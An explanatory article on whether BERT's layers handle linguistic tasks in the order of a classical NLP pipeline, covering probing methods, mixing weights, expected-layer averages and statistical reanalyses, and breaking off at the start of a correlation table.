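# Do linguistic tasks follow a clean order across BERT's layers? The reanalyses and what they found

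## The claim that BERT's layers follow the order of a language-processing pipeline

BERT is a language model that Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google published in 2018. It represents each word in a text as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the text around the word. Few models have had their inner workings studied by so many researchers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers, the family of models BERT belongs to, and 30% of the results it collected concern BERT. In 2019 a claim appeared that was soon widely repeated. It holds that BERT's layers, from bottom to top, handle the tasks of linguistic analysis in the same order as older software: word classes, then sentence structure, then meaning.

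The "pipeline" is an older kind of language software that ran several programs over a sentence in turn. A tagger marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A parser used the tags to work out the grammatical structure. Later programs used the parse to work out who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argue that treating this design as traditional is a naive view of the field's history. They say that the pioneers of machine translation wanted to carry ambiguity forward through every level of analysis, and that the strict pipeline gained ground only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Still, some systems did work this way, and Niu and colleagues report that researchers now widely accept the pipeline as a description of BERT.

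### Layers and probes

BERT first cuts a text into words and pieces of words and looks up a starting vector for each. These starting vectors are layer 0, where the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. Further layers then revise the vectors, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. In each layer, every position gathers a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, a step called attention, and a small network transforms the result. As Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) explain in *A Primer in BERTology*, each layer also has a skip connection, which adds the old vector back in. A layer therefore edits its input more than it replaces it, which is one reason to expect that information that is easy to read from lower layers will often remain readable in higher ones.

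BERT learned by predicting hidden words and judging whether two sentences were adjacent in the source text. Neither task uses part-of-speech tags or parse trees. If BERT's vectors encode such grammatical information anyway, it is a by-product of learning to predict hidden words, which is what made the question interesting.

Researchers use probes to look for linguistic properties in BERT's layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier that learns to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. For example, to test whether layer 5 encodes parts of speech, a researcher runs a hand-annotated corpus through BERT, records the layer-5 vectors (the "activations"), and trains a small classifier to predict each word's tag from its vector. BERT itself doesn't change while the probe learns. If the probe then tags new sentences well, the researcher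 concludes that the layer-5 vectors contained information about parts of speech.

### Edge probing

Part-of-speech tagging labels single words, while coreference resolution links two expressions that may be far apart, so comparing them requires a common format. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) provided one, called edge probing. The probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of text and predicts the label for the span or pair.

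Their main example is the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand." The table below gives their labels for it, except the dependency label, which follows the convention in their example for that task. In that example, "Atmosphere is always fun", "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun", so "it" is the subject of "brand" here. The last two tasks need other sentences. The scores are F1 scores for BERT-large, out of 100. F1 combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are found. One column shows a probe's score using only layer 0, and the other shows its score using a learned mixture of all layers.

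| Task | Span or spans | Label | Dataset | Layer 0 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" | noun | OntoNotes 5.0 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituent | "is a global brand" | verb phrase | OntoNotes 5.0 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependency | "it" + "brand" | nominal subject | English Web Treebank | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Named entity | "Disney" | organization | OntoNotes 5.0 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
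| Semantic role | "is" + "The important thing about Disney" | Arg1, a numbered role | OntoNotes 5.0 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "Disney" + "it" | same referent | OntoNotes 5.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-role | "endorsed" + "It" (in "It endorsed the White House strategy") | awareness, among others | Semantic Proto-Roles (two sets) | 79.6 and 81.6 | 85.8 and 84.1 |
| Relation | "burst" + "pressure" (the pressure caused the burst) | cause and effect | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

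A constituent is a phrase that forms a unit in the sentence, and a dependency links a word to the word it grammatically depends on. A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher and John is the one pushed. Proto-roles split such roles into separate properties, such as whether Mary was aware of what she was doing.

The probe receives nothing from outside its spans, so if it correctly predicts that "it" refers to Disney, those two spans' vectors must already contain information about the rest of the sentence. The researchers also give the probe the correct spans. It only has to label constituents and verb arguments, not find them, so "parsing" in the 2019 claim refers only to the labelling half of parsing.

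Most words usually appear as one part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe already scores 88 at layer 0, where it has no information about context. It can gain less than nine points from all 24 layers together, compared with nearly sixteen for coreference and semantic roles. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, found a similar result with a multilingual BERT, whose vectors yielded more information about parts of speech than ordinary context-free word vectors in only five of eleven languages.

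### The two studies of 2019

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) located each of these eight tasks within the layers of BERT-base and BERT-large. They kept both models frozen and used two measures, the weight a probe learned to put on each layer and the improvement in a probe's score as it received each additional layer. They concluded that the tasks appear in the expected order, with parts of speech lowest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and finally coreference. (The abstract puts named entities between parsing and semantic roles.) The stated sequence omits the other two tasks, proto-roles and relations.

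"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" reports a less tidy order than its title suggests. Only the syntactic tasks sit in a fairly narrow range of layers, while the semantic ones spread across nearly the whole network. The paper also reports that probes could label most examples correctly within layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, and attributes this to shortcuts. An earlier experiment by Tenney, Xia and colleagues makes that explanation plausible. The word "caused" in a sentence, for example, is a strong hint that the relation is one of cause and effect. Telling a context-free probe which words the sentence contained recovered over 70% of the improvement that ELMo, a contextual model that preceded BERT, gave on classifying relations. If the early layers are enough for the easy examples in every task, the differences between tasks must come from the harder examples.

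Tenney, Das and Pavlick also concede that the order holds only in the aggregate. It can run the other way in single sentences, and their conference poster showed two cases. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", from a sports report, the probes identify "toronto" as the thing smoked, a semantic role, by layer 2 or 3. Its entity label changes from a place to an organization, the team, only afterwards, somewhere in layers 3 to 7. In the other sentence, "china today" is the name of an organization, not a country plus a date. Even the part-of-speech label of "today" changes there, from common noun to proper noun, in layers 3 to 5, whereas a real pipeline would have finished tagging long before.

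Tenney and colleagues also warned that a probe can find a pattern without showing that BERT relies on it, and can miss a pattern that is present. Rogers and colleagues quote their remark that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used."

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They used BERT-base, one layer at a time, and they probed whole sentences. The vector they took to represent a sentence was that of a special marker which BERT places at the start of every input. Their ten tasks came from SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors, and it was Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, who had designed the tasks and sorted them into three groups:

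- Surface: how long the sentence is, and which of 1,000 given words it contains.
- Syntax: whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words, how deep the parse tree is, and which constituents stand at its top.
- Semantics: the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, the same for its object, whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one, and whether two joined clauses have changed places.

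Jawahar and colleagues concluded that surface information lies at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Some of their results fit this order very well. The sentence-length probe is right 96.2% of the time at layer 3 and only 69.5% at layer 12. The probe for top constituents does best at layer 7, with 84.1%. The probe for replaced words starts at chance in layer 1 and rises to 65.2% at layer 12. But only this one of the five semantic tasks has its best score at the top layer. The other four peak between layers 6 and 9, as do all three syntactic tasks, which is why Niu and colleagues call the conclusion about semantics puzzling. The tense probe hardly changes over the upper two thirds of the model, scoring 89.5% at layer 5, 90.0% at layer 9 and 89.5% at layer 12.

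The labels are also a problem, because it is odd to call the number of a subject "semantic". Conneau and colleagues reasoned that a model which treats words as unanalysed units has to infer tense and number from what the sentence denotes, but they admitted that "the boundary between syntactic and semantic tasks is somewhat arbitrary." If tense and the two number tasks count as syntactic, only two tasks remain to support the claim about semantics.

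Two smaller experiments by Jawahar and colleagues complicate this ordering. The first grouped the vectors of short phrases into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The match was best at layer 1 and about half as good from layer 8 up. One kind of constituent information was therefore clearest at the lowest layer, although the task about top constituents had given its best results in the middle layers. The second experiment tested whether a probe could tell if a verb should be singular or plural as the number of misleading nouns between the verb and its subject varied. With none, layer 1 scored 90.9 and the best layer, layer 8, scored 95.7. With four, layer 1 scored 20 and the best layer, now layer 9, scored 48.9. So even for this one syntactic task, whether the low layers suffice depends on which sentences are in the test.

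The two studies agree only loosely. Both place syntax below semantics, but they cover different things under each heading and share no task. One probed spans, and the other probed whole sentences. SentEval does not include semantic roles or coreference, which make up the upper half of the order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick proposed. Niu and colleagues later tested both sets of results statistically and judged the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

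### What it means for a layer to hold information

Although it is natural to picture the claim this way, BERT cannot literally store parts of speech in one layer and coreference in another, for a reason that is not specific to BERT.

The argument comes from Pimentel and colleagues. Call the sentence S and the linguistic label T. The mutual information I(T; S) measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears once one knows the sentence. Now let BERT process the sentence. Its output depends on nothing but S, and a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that processing can lose information about T but can never create it:

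I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

Suppose also that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. This is a mild assumption, since there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences (Pimentel and colleagues ignore the rounding that real computers do). One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so no information has been lost either, and BERT's output contains exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence does.

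The same reasoning applies between layers. BERT computes layer 8 only from layer 7, so layer 8 as a whole cannot contain any information about coreference that layer 7 lacks. All of that information is already in layer 0, which represents only the words and their positions.

A probe receives only one or two spans rather than the whole layer, so attention can add information that those spans lacked at layer 0, where the vector for "it" contains nothing about Disney. But every position already draws on every other in layer 1. If the resulting vectors are unique to their sentences, as assumed, then any one of them is enough in principle to identify the whole sentence, and later layers can add no further information about the sentence.

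The ease of extracting linguistic information does change from layer to layer. A sentence determines its own parse, but a small classifier cannot compute that parse from a row of word vectors. The same classifier can recover it if several layers of BERT have rearranged the vectors so that subjects lie in one direction and objects in another. Saying that a task is "located" in a layer is therefore a claim about ease of extraction, which depends on the probe's size and the amount of training data. Pimentel and colleagues thought that the field should study ease of extraction and noted that hardly anyone had tried to define it. A larger probe might extract coreference from a lower layer than a smaller one can. The 2019 results still have value, but their layer numbers describe BERT and the probe together, so a different probe may give a different number.

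### Three readings of the claim

Even if "location" means ease of extraction, the sentence "BERT's layers follow the pipeline order" can mean at least three things, and the 2019 texts switch between them. The abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* refers to "regions responsible for each step", which suggests separate places. The evidence in the body of the paper is mostly averages. The poster's question of whether the layers "make sequential decisions" is about time.

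On the **distinct peaks** reading, each task has its own narrow band of layers where its labels are much easier to extract than elsewhere, and these bands follow one another up the stack. Most people probably understand the phrase "syntax in the middle, semantics at the top" this way. This is also the strongest version of the claim, and the concession about semantic tasks already counts against it. Niu and colleagues consider the data equally consistent with parallel stripes, where surface, syntactic and semantic information all run through the whole stack and semantic information is the most evenly distributed. In their review, Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies most often report the middle layers as best for syntax, but typically describe the encoding there as "stronger, rather than exclusive".

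One way to order the tasks is to compute an average layer for each and compare the averages. These can differ clearly even when the tasks draw on mostly the same layers. Suppose a probe for one task gains equally from each of layers 1 to 20, and a probe for another gains equally from each of layers 5 to 24. The averages are 10.5 and 14.5, but sixteen layers help both tasks equally. If half of a task's gains come at layer 1 and half at layer 23, the average is layer 12, where the probe gains nothing. An order of averages is a real finding about BERT, but a much weaker one than showing that different tasks are handled in different layers.

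One version of the claim is about **order of first appearance**, meaning the lowest layer at which a probe can read a task's labels. This version is closest to how a pipeline works, since a pipeline's parser needs the tagger's output before it can start. It can hold even if two tasks are easiest to read at the same layer, as long as one became readable at a lower layer. But if a probe can label the easy examples of every task within a few layers and the hard ones only much later, the layer where a task first appears depends on how accurate the probe has to be. An order of appearance also wouldn't show whether the later result depends on the earlier one, as it does in a pipeline. Testing that would require removing the part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors and checking whether semantic roles become harder to read.

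## How mixing weights and cumulative scores place a task in the layers

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* uses two measures to place a task in BERT's layers: the mixing weights learned in training and the cumulative scores on held-out sentences. Each measure gives a number for every layer, and these numbers are reduced to an average layer for the task. The order reported in 2019 is the order of these averages.

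### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

The mixing weights come from ELMo. Its designers wanted to hand other programs one vector per word, and in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) they let each task learn its own weighted sum of the layers. For BERT-large, which has 24 layers on top of layer 0, the vector that a probe receives for a word is

h = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

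h₀ is the word's vector at layer 0, h₁ is its vector at layer 1, and so on. The mixing weights s₀ to s₂₄ are all positive and sum to one. The factor γ is a single number that scales the whole sum, which ELMo's designers found helpful in training.

If training adjusted the weights directly, it might push some of them below zero. It therefore adjusts 25 other numbers, a₀ to a₂₄, which may take any value, and a function called softmax turns these into weights:

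sₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + … + exp(a₂₄))

If all the a's are equal, every layer has a weight of 0.04. Raising one of them by 2 increases its layer's weight to 0.24 and lowers each of the others to about 0.03. The probe learns the a's together with its other parameters, to best label the training examples. The mixing adds only 26 numbers to a probe, and the weights are the same for every sentence.

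Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret a higher weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task. Their summary of the 25 weights is the centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = 0×s₀ + 1×s₁ + 2×s₂ + … + 24×s₂₄

Because the weights sum to one, this is a weighted average of the layer numbers. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) treats the weights as probabilities, where a higher weight means the probe is more likely to use information from that layer.

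There is some reason to trust this reading. When *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied the method to a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, the weights mostly formed smooth curves across the layers, even though the formula doesn't encode the layers' order. If the weights were accidents of training, those of neighbouring layers would be unrelated.

But how researchers train a probe also affects its weights. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), which studied models like ELMo, the weights for semantic roles were almost constant across layers because the researchers had to regularise them (keep them from becoming extreme) to make training stable. These flat weights are therefore not evidence that the models encode semantic roles equally in all layers.

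Mixing weights can be fairly flat even when probes score very differently on different layers. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) covers 247 tasks about word forms, such as the case of a noun, in many languages. The largest mixing weight was never more than 2.22 times the smallest. But probes using only one of the lowest layers scored about ten percentage points below those using the full mixture, while probes using only an upper layer scored about the same as the mixture. A probe can learn to ignore unhelpful parts of the weighted sum, so training may do little to lower an unhelpful layer's weight.

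### Adding one layer at a time

A mixing weight is a parameter of the probe and has no direct connection to how many examples the probe gets right, so a weight of 0.2 at a layer doesn't mean that a fifth of the examples become solvable there. Tenney, Das and Pavlick wanted a second measure that was directly connected to the number of correct examples. Probing each layer separately, as Jawahar and colleagues had done, would not have satisfied them, because the information about a span may be spread over several layers, and BERT may discard at a high layer information that was present at a lower one.

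They therefore trained a series of probes for each task. The first probe sees only layer 0. The second sees a learned mixture of layers 0 and 1, the third a mixture of layers 0, 1 and 2, and so on until the last probe sees everything. All of them have nearly the same number of parameters. The differential score of a layer is the improvement that comes with it:

Δₖ = (F1 of the probe that sees layers 0 to k) − (F1 of the probe that sees layers 0 to k−1)

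The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these improvements:

expected layer = (1×Δ₁ + 2×Δ₂ + … + 24×Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄)

Layer 0 has no differential score, so examples that a probe can label without context don't lower the average. Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe the result as approximately the first layer at which a probe can correctly label an example that it could not label from layer 0. The description is approximate because F1 is not a count of examples, and a probe that labels an example correctly at one layer may get it wrong at the next.

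A model with four layers is enough to see how the measure behaves. The scores below are invented.

| Layers the probe sees | F1 on task A | Gain | F1 on task B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | | 50 | |
| 0 to 1 | 85 | 15 | 55 | 5 |
| 0 to 2 | 88 | 3 | 60 | 5 |
| 0 to 3 | 89 | 1 | 65 | 5 |
| 0 to 4 | 90 | 1 | 70 | 5 |

For task A, the expected layer is (1×15 + 2×3 + 3×1 + 4×1) / 20 = 28/20 = 1.4. Three quarters of the gain comes at layer 1, so 1.4 describes fairly well where the gain occurs. For task B, the expected layer is (1×5 + 2×5 + 3×5 + 4×5) / 20 = 50/20 = 2.5, but each layer contributes the same gain, so nothing in particular happens between layers 2 and 3.

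The gains always add up to the last score minus the first, which is 20 points for both tasks here, so the sum can also be written as the total of the distances between each earlier probe's score and the final one. For task A, these distances are 20, 5, 2 and 1, which again add up to 28. For task B, they are 20, 15, 10 and 5, which add up to 50. The expected layer thus measures how slowly a score approaches its final value. Task B needs more layers than task A to get equally close to its final score, but it would be a mistake to say that the model handles task B in the middle layers.

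### What an average does with spread

In BERT-large, a probe that gave all 25 layers the same weight would have a centre of gravity of 12, the average of the numbers from 0 to 24. If its score rose by the same amount with each of the 24 contextual layers, its expected layer would be 12.5. (In BERT-base the figures are 6 and 6.5.) A middling average can therefore come from a task spread evenly across the layers, as well as from one concentrated in the middle. Compared with a task whose gains come mostly in the first few layers, an even task with an expected layer of 12.5 can also look like one that BERT handles much higher up.

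For relations and semantic proto-roles, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found nearly uniform mixing weights and gradual gains across almost all layers. For named entities, probes solved many examples at layer 1, and the rest were spread over many later layers. Niu and colleagues point out that the largest differential score falls within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. Placing each task at the layer that helps it most would therefore put nearly all of them at the bottom of BERT. The expected layers differ mainly because some tasks keep improving through more of the later layers.

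Tenney, Das and Pavlick did report the spread. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, or K for short, which expresses how far a set of weights is from being even. For the mixing weights of BERT-large it is

K = s₀ × log(25 × s₀) + s₁ × log(25 × s₁) + … + s₂₄ × log(25 × s₂₄)

If every weight is 1/25, every logarithm is log 1, or zero, so K is zero. If a single layer has all the weight, K reaches its maximum, log 25, which is 4.64 bits in base 2. For differential scores, we first divide each gain by the total so that the gains also sum to one. Task A in the table has the values 0.75, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which give a K of 0.85 bits out of a possible 2, while Task B has a K of zero. In the study of word forms, the least even set of weights had a K of about 0.08 bits, out of a possible 3.70 for 13 layers.

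K doesn't depend on which layers have the weight. If task A made its big jump at layer 4 instead of layer 1, with the other gains in reverse order too, its K would still be 0.85, but its expected layer would go from 1.4 to 3.6. Both numbers are needed because the average shows which way a distribution leans, while a small K shows that the distribution is too even for the average to place the task at a particular depth.

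Syntactic tasks are concentrated in a narrow range of layers and have high values of K on both measures, while semantic tasks are spread more widely and have low values. Tenney, Das and Pavlick left open whether BERT has difficulty representing semantic distinctions or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localize. In either case, the tasks later in the pipeline order are also more spread out, as Niu and colleagues later confirmed with correlation tests, and an average can't separate a task's position from its spread.

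Niu and colleagues also object to the averaging itself. They call the expected layer a "layer torque" because a gain counts for more at a higher layer, just as a weight turns a lever more when it hangs further from the pivot. They consider averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy because the numbers are ordinal, meaning they only give the layers' order. Nobody has shown that the step from layer 1 to layer 2 involves as much processing as the step from layer 20 to layer 21.

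The expected layer treats layers as evenly spaced, and this assumption can change the order of some tasks. Suppose one task makes half its gains at layer 1 and half at layer 4, for an average of 2.5, while another makes all its gains at layer 2. The second task is placed earlier. But if layers 3 and 4 do very little, a more faithful numbering of the four layers might be 1, 2, 2.1 and 2.2. The first task then averages 1.6, and the order reverses. This cannot happen with tasks A and B. After layers 1, 2 and 3, task A has made 75%, 90% and 95% of its gains, against 25%, 50% and 75% for task B. Because task A is ahead after each of these layers, it stays ahead under any numbering that keeps the layers in sequence. The order of two tasks depends on the untested assumption about spacing only if their cumulative curves cross.

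### Why the two measures disagree

If both measures located the same thing, they should at least point to the same part of the network. They don't. In BERT-large, the differential scores for many tasks are highest in layers 1 to 7, whereas the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. (In BERT-base the weights concentrate at about the same relative height.)

Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts, and one of their own sentences, "he saw the hurt man, but he went around him", shows an example. From layer 0 alone, the probe correctly links "him" to the hurt man and the two instances of "he" to each other. Layer 0 has no context, so the probe must be relying on the words themselves, which happen to give the right answer here. Rejecting the wrong pairs takes more layers and happens in several stages. In another sentence, "he would not stop to help him either", the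 BERT-base probes' prediction that "he" and "him" are different people becomes stable only at layer 8.

A differential score counts easy and hard examples together, so a different mixture of examples would give a different expected layer. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) tested this by varying the length of the text that each prediction requires.

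Shortcuts explain why the gains come early, but not why the mixing weights favour such high layers. A likely reason is that the probe behind these weights has access to all layers at once, and nothing makes it favour the earliest one that helps. In task A, if the model has skip connections like BERT's, layer 4 may well retain most of what was useful in layer 1, along with the small improvements made since. The probe could then put nearly all its weight on layer 4, which would give a centre of gravity close to 4, even though the expected layer for the same model and task is 1.4. This explanation fits a 2019 finding that the largest weights lay on or just after the last layers that still improved the F1 score, especially where the weights were highly concentrated.

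On this account, the expected layer tracks when information arrives, and the centre of gravity tracks where the probe finds it in its most complete form. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reasonably call the two measures complementary. But they can give answers many layers apart, so a claim that BERT-large handles dependencies "at" some layer must specify the measure. The two measures could still agree on the order of the tasks, though that order is much clearer in the expected layers than in the centres of gravity.

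### When an extra layer lowers the score

Some differential scores are negative, even though giving a probe one more layer takes away no information and so should never lower its score. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found this particularly in the last one or two layers. They attribute it to distracting features that a new layer can add. The probe learns patterns in these features that hold for the training sentences only by chance, and then does worse on new sentences.

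Niu and colleagues consider the drops too frequent and too large to ignore. If overfitting causes them, every differential score, including the positive ones, reflects both what the layer adds and how well the probe happens to generalise, and the two are hard to separate. Scores also vary somewhat between training runs of the same probe with different random starting values.

The expected layer is sensitive to these drops because it multiplies each one by its layer number. Suppose the scores in a four-layer model, starting at layer 0, are 70, 85, 90, 90 and 88. The gains are 15, 5, 0 and −2, so the expected layer is (15 + 10 + 0 − 8) / 18 = 0.94, which is below layer 1, the lowest layer in the average. With a final score of 90, it would have been 1.25. In a deeper model, a much smaller drop can have a large effect. If a probe on BERT-large has gains that total 8 points and give an expected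 layer of 4, and layer 24 then lowers the score by half a point, the expected layer falls to 2.7. For parts of speech, where all of BERT-large adds fewer than nine points to the layer-0 score, half a point of noise near the top could move the task past its neighbour in the order.

Repeating the training with several random seeds gives some protection. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used the expected layer on both sizes of BERT and trained every probe five times. The probes reconstructed parse trees and were scored on the share of links between words they got right. Scores levelled off around the middle layers and did not decline after that, although earlier studies that probed one layer at a time had found a decline. The paper attributes the difference to the cumulative mixture, since a probe with access to all the layers can still use the middle ones. The risk of falling scores with this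 method therefore depends on the task and the probe, and researchers can check for them before computing an average.

### Weights that compensate for the size of the vectors

A different objection applies only to the mixing weights. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, argue that a weight depends on the size of a layer's vectors as well as on the information in them. The size, or norm, of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each layer contributes its weight times its vector to the mixture, so a layer with short vectors needs a large weight to have much effect.

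Suppose a probe mixes only layers 1 and 2, which are equally informative about a task but in different ways, and it does best when both contribute equally. If layer 1's vectors have a norm of 1 and layer 2's have a norm of 10, equal contributions require s₁ × 1 = s₂ × 10. The weights sum to one, so s₁ is 10/11, or 0.91, and s₂ is 0.09. Anyone who interprets the weights as amounts of information would conclude that layer 1 has ten times as much as layer 2. The centre of gravity is 1.09, when it should be 1.5. The factor γ doesn't correct this, because it scales both contributions equally.

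To see whether this happens in real models, Fayyaz and colleagues measured the norms in BERT and in XLNet, a related model trained to predict words in shuffled order. They recorded the norms of 500 sampled tokens (whole words, or the first pieces of split words) at each layer of both models and averaged the results over three such runs. In XLNet the norms vary drastically, and those of the embedding layer (layer 0) are far smaller than all the others.

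That casts doubt on an odd result by Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*. They compared six ways of turning the word vectors in a span into a single vector, and also looked at the mixing weights their probes learned. For coreference in XLNet, the two best methods put the most weight on the embedding layer. This is odd because "it" has the same vector in every sentence at that layer, which should be little help in deciding what "it" refers to. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the weight was making up for the layer's tiny norms. Their explanation is persuasive but not proven, because they measured the norms in the smaller version of XLNet and the odd result came from the larger one. Toshniwal and colleagues also found that learning the weights for XLNet barely improved on a plain average of the layers, so the unusual weighting can't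 have helped the probe much.

The objection is much weaker for BERT, whose norms stay at about the same level from layer to layer. Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge this, although they add that even minor differences might affect the conclusions. The norms are also a property of the model and are largely the same whatever the task. If one layer of BERT has slightly shorter vectors, it will get some extra weight in the probes for parts of speech and coreference alike. This would shift all the centres of gravity towards that layer, distorting the layer numbers more than the order of the tasks. The problem mainly affects comparisons between models, such as the claim that coreference sits lower in XLNet than in BERT.

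A simple fix is to bring the vectors of all layers to a common scale before mixing them. Fayyaz and colleagues report mixing weights computed this way in their appendix, though for their main results they switched to scoring each layer separately by description length. *Deep contextualized word representations* had already recommended normalising the layers in some cases, because the activations of different layers have different distributions. The formula in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* does not include this step.

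This problem largely doesn't affect the expected layer. The cumulative probes use the same kind of mixture, but the expected layer depends only on their F1 scores, not their weights. A probe can compensate for a layer's short vectors by giving that layer a large weight, without necessarily lowering its score.

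## Statistical re-tests and a probe that picks layers for each sentence

In the two 2019 studies, researchers judged the order of tasks by eye from tables and charts. In 2022, Niu and colleagues ran statistical tests on the published numbers, then built a probe called GridLoc that picks layers separately for each sentence. They concluded that the evidence for a pipeline in BERT is inconclusive at best, though some of their tests support that conclusion much better than others.

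### Best layers and Kendall's tau

The simplest way to assign a task to a layer is to pick the layer where its probe scores highest, as Jawahar and colleagues apparently did informally. The table below lists the best layers from their BERT-base results. The last column shows a different assignment by Niu and colleagues, in which no two tasks may share a layer.

| Task | Group | Best layer | Score there (%) | Layer without sharing |
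|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 3 |
| Word content | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 4 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 6 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 8 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 11 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 5 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 9 |
| Object number | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 7 |
| Replaced word | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 12 |
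| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 10 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree by counting pairs. Here one ordering is the group (surface, then syntactic, then semantic) and the other is the best layer. A pair of tasks from different groups is concordant if the task from the later group has the higher best layer, and discordant if it has the lower one. Tau is 1 when the orderings agree perfectly, near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 when one reverses the other. The figures in the paper match the version of tau that corrects for ties:

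τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, P is the number of pairs from different groups, and Q is the number of pairs with different best layers.

The interesting comparison is syntax against semantics. Three syntactic and five semantic tasks make 15 pairs. Tree depth, at layer 6, lies below four of the semantic tasks and level with subject number. Top constituents, at layer 7, lie below tense, replaced word and swapped clauses, level with object number, and above subject number. Swapped neighbours, at layer 9, lie below only the replaced-word task, above both number tasks, and level with the other two. That makes eight concordant pairs, three discordant ones and four ties. Among all 28 pairs that these eight tasks can form, 23 have different best layers, so

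τ = (8 − 3) / √(15 × 23) = 5 / 18.6 = 0.269

This is hardly better than chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight tasks as syntactic, 20 would give a tau at least this high (Niu and colleagues don't report this check).

Including the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, raises τ to a moderate 0.596. Both peak in lower layers than all eight other tasks, which adds 16 concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so τ becomes 21 / √(31 × 40). These two tasks account for 16 of the 21 points in the numerator, but no traditional pipeline had a stage for measuring sentence length or checking whether a certain word was present.

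Even the low position of sentence length needs careful interpretation. Jawahar and colleagues also probed an untrained BERT with random weights, and from layer 6 upward it beat the trained model on this task, by 21.4 points at layer 12. They suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information at the expense of such basic features. So sentence length peaks in the lower layers because the trained model loses that information higher up, which is different from being a first step of processing that later steps build on.

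Tau also treats each task's best layer as certain, although many of them win by small margins. Niu and colleagues point out that the tense scores differ by at most 0.3 percentage points between layer 6, clearly in the middle, and layer 11, clearly near the top. Layer 9 scores highest at 90.0%, and layers 7, 8 and 11 all reach 89.9%. Tau for syntax against semantics would have been 0.16 if layer 7 had scored highest, and 0.31 if layer 11 had.

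The assignment without sharing shows this fragility. It gives ten tasks ten different layers, chosen to maximize the product of their accuracies. Tense drops from layer 9 to layer 5, since the move lowers its accuracy by only half a point, and subject number rises from 6 to 9. Eight of the 15 pairs are now concordant and seven discordant, and tau for syntax against semantics falls to 0.049. (With the surface tasks included, it is 0.455.) Perfect order would score only 0.73 under this method, because tasks in the same group can no longer tie, but 0.049 is still close to zero. However, there is no reason to expect each task to have its own layer in BERT, so the rule against sharing is artificial.

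All these numbers depend on the group labels. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that tense and the number of a subject or object belong under semantics, and Niu and colleagues agreed in a footnote that these are arguably syntactic or morphological (a matter of word forms). They did not rerun the test with the labels changed. Moving these three tasks to the syntactic group raises tau from 0.269 to 0.60. Of the twelve remaining pairs, ten are concordant, two are ties and none are discordant.

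The new figure isn't strong evidence either, because only two semantic tasks remain and 3 of the 28 ways to choose two tasks out of eight would give a result at least as strong. Still, it points towards the 2019 order, and the weak correlation of 0.269 depends on a classification that its critics reject.

### Correlations with the pipeline order

Niu and colleagues numbered the eight tasks in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* from 1 to 8: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles, and relations. They correlated these positions with several measures taken from the paper, using Pearson's r, which ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely points follow a straight line. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated.

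| Measure for each task | r with pipeline order | p |
|---|---|---|
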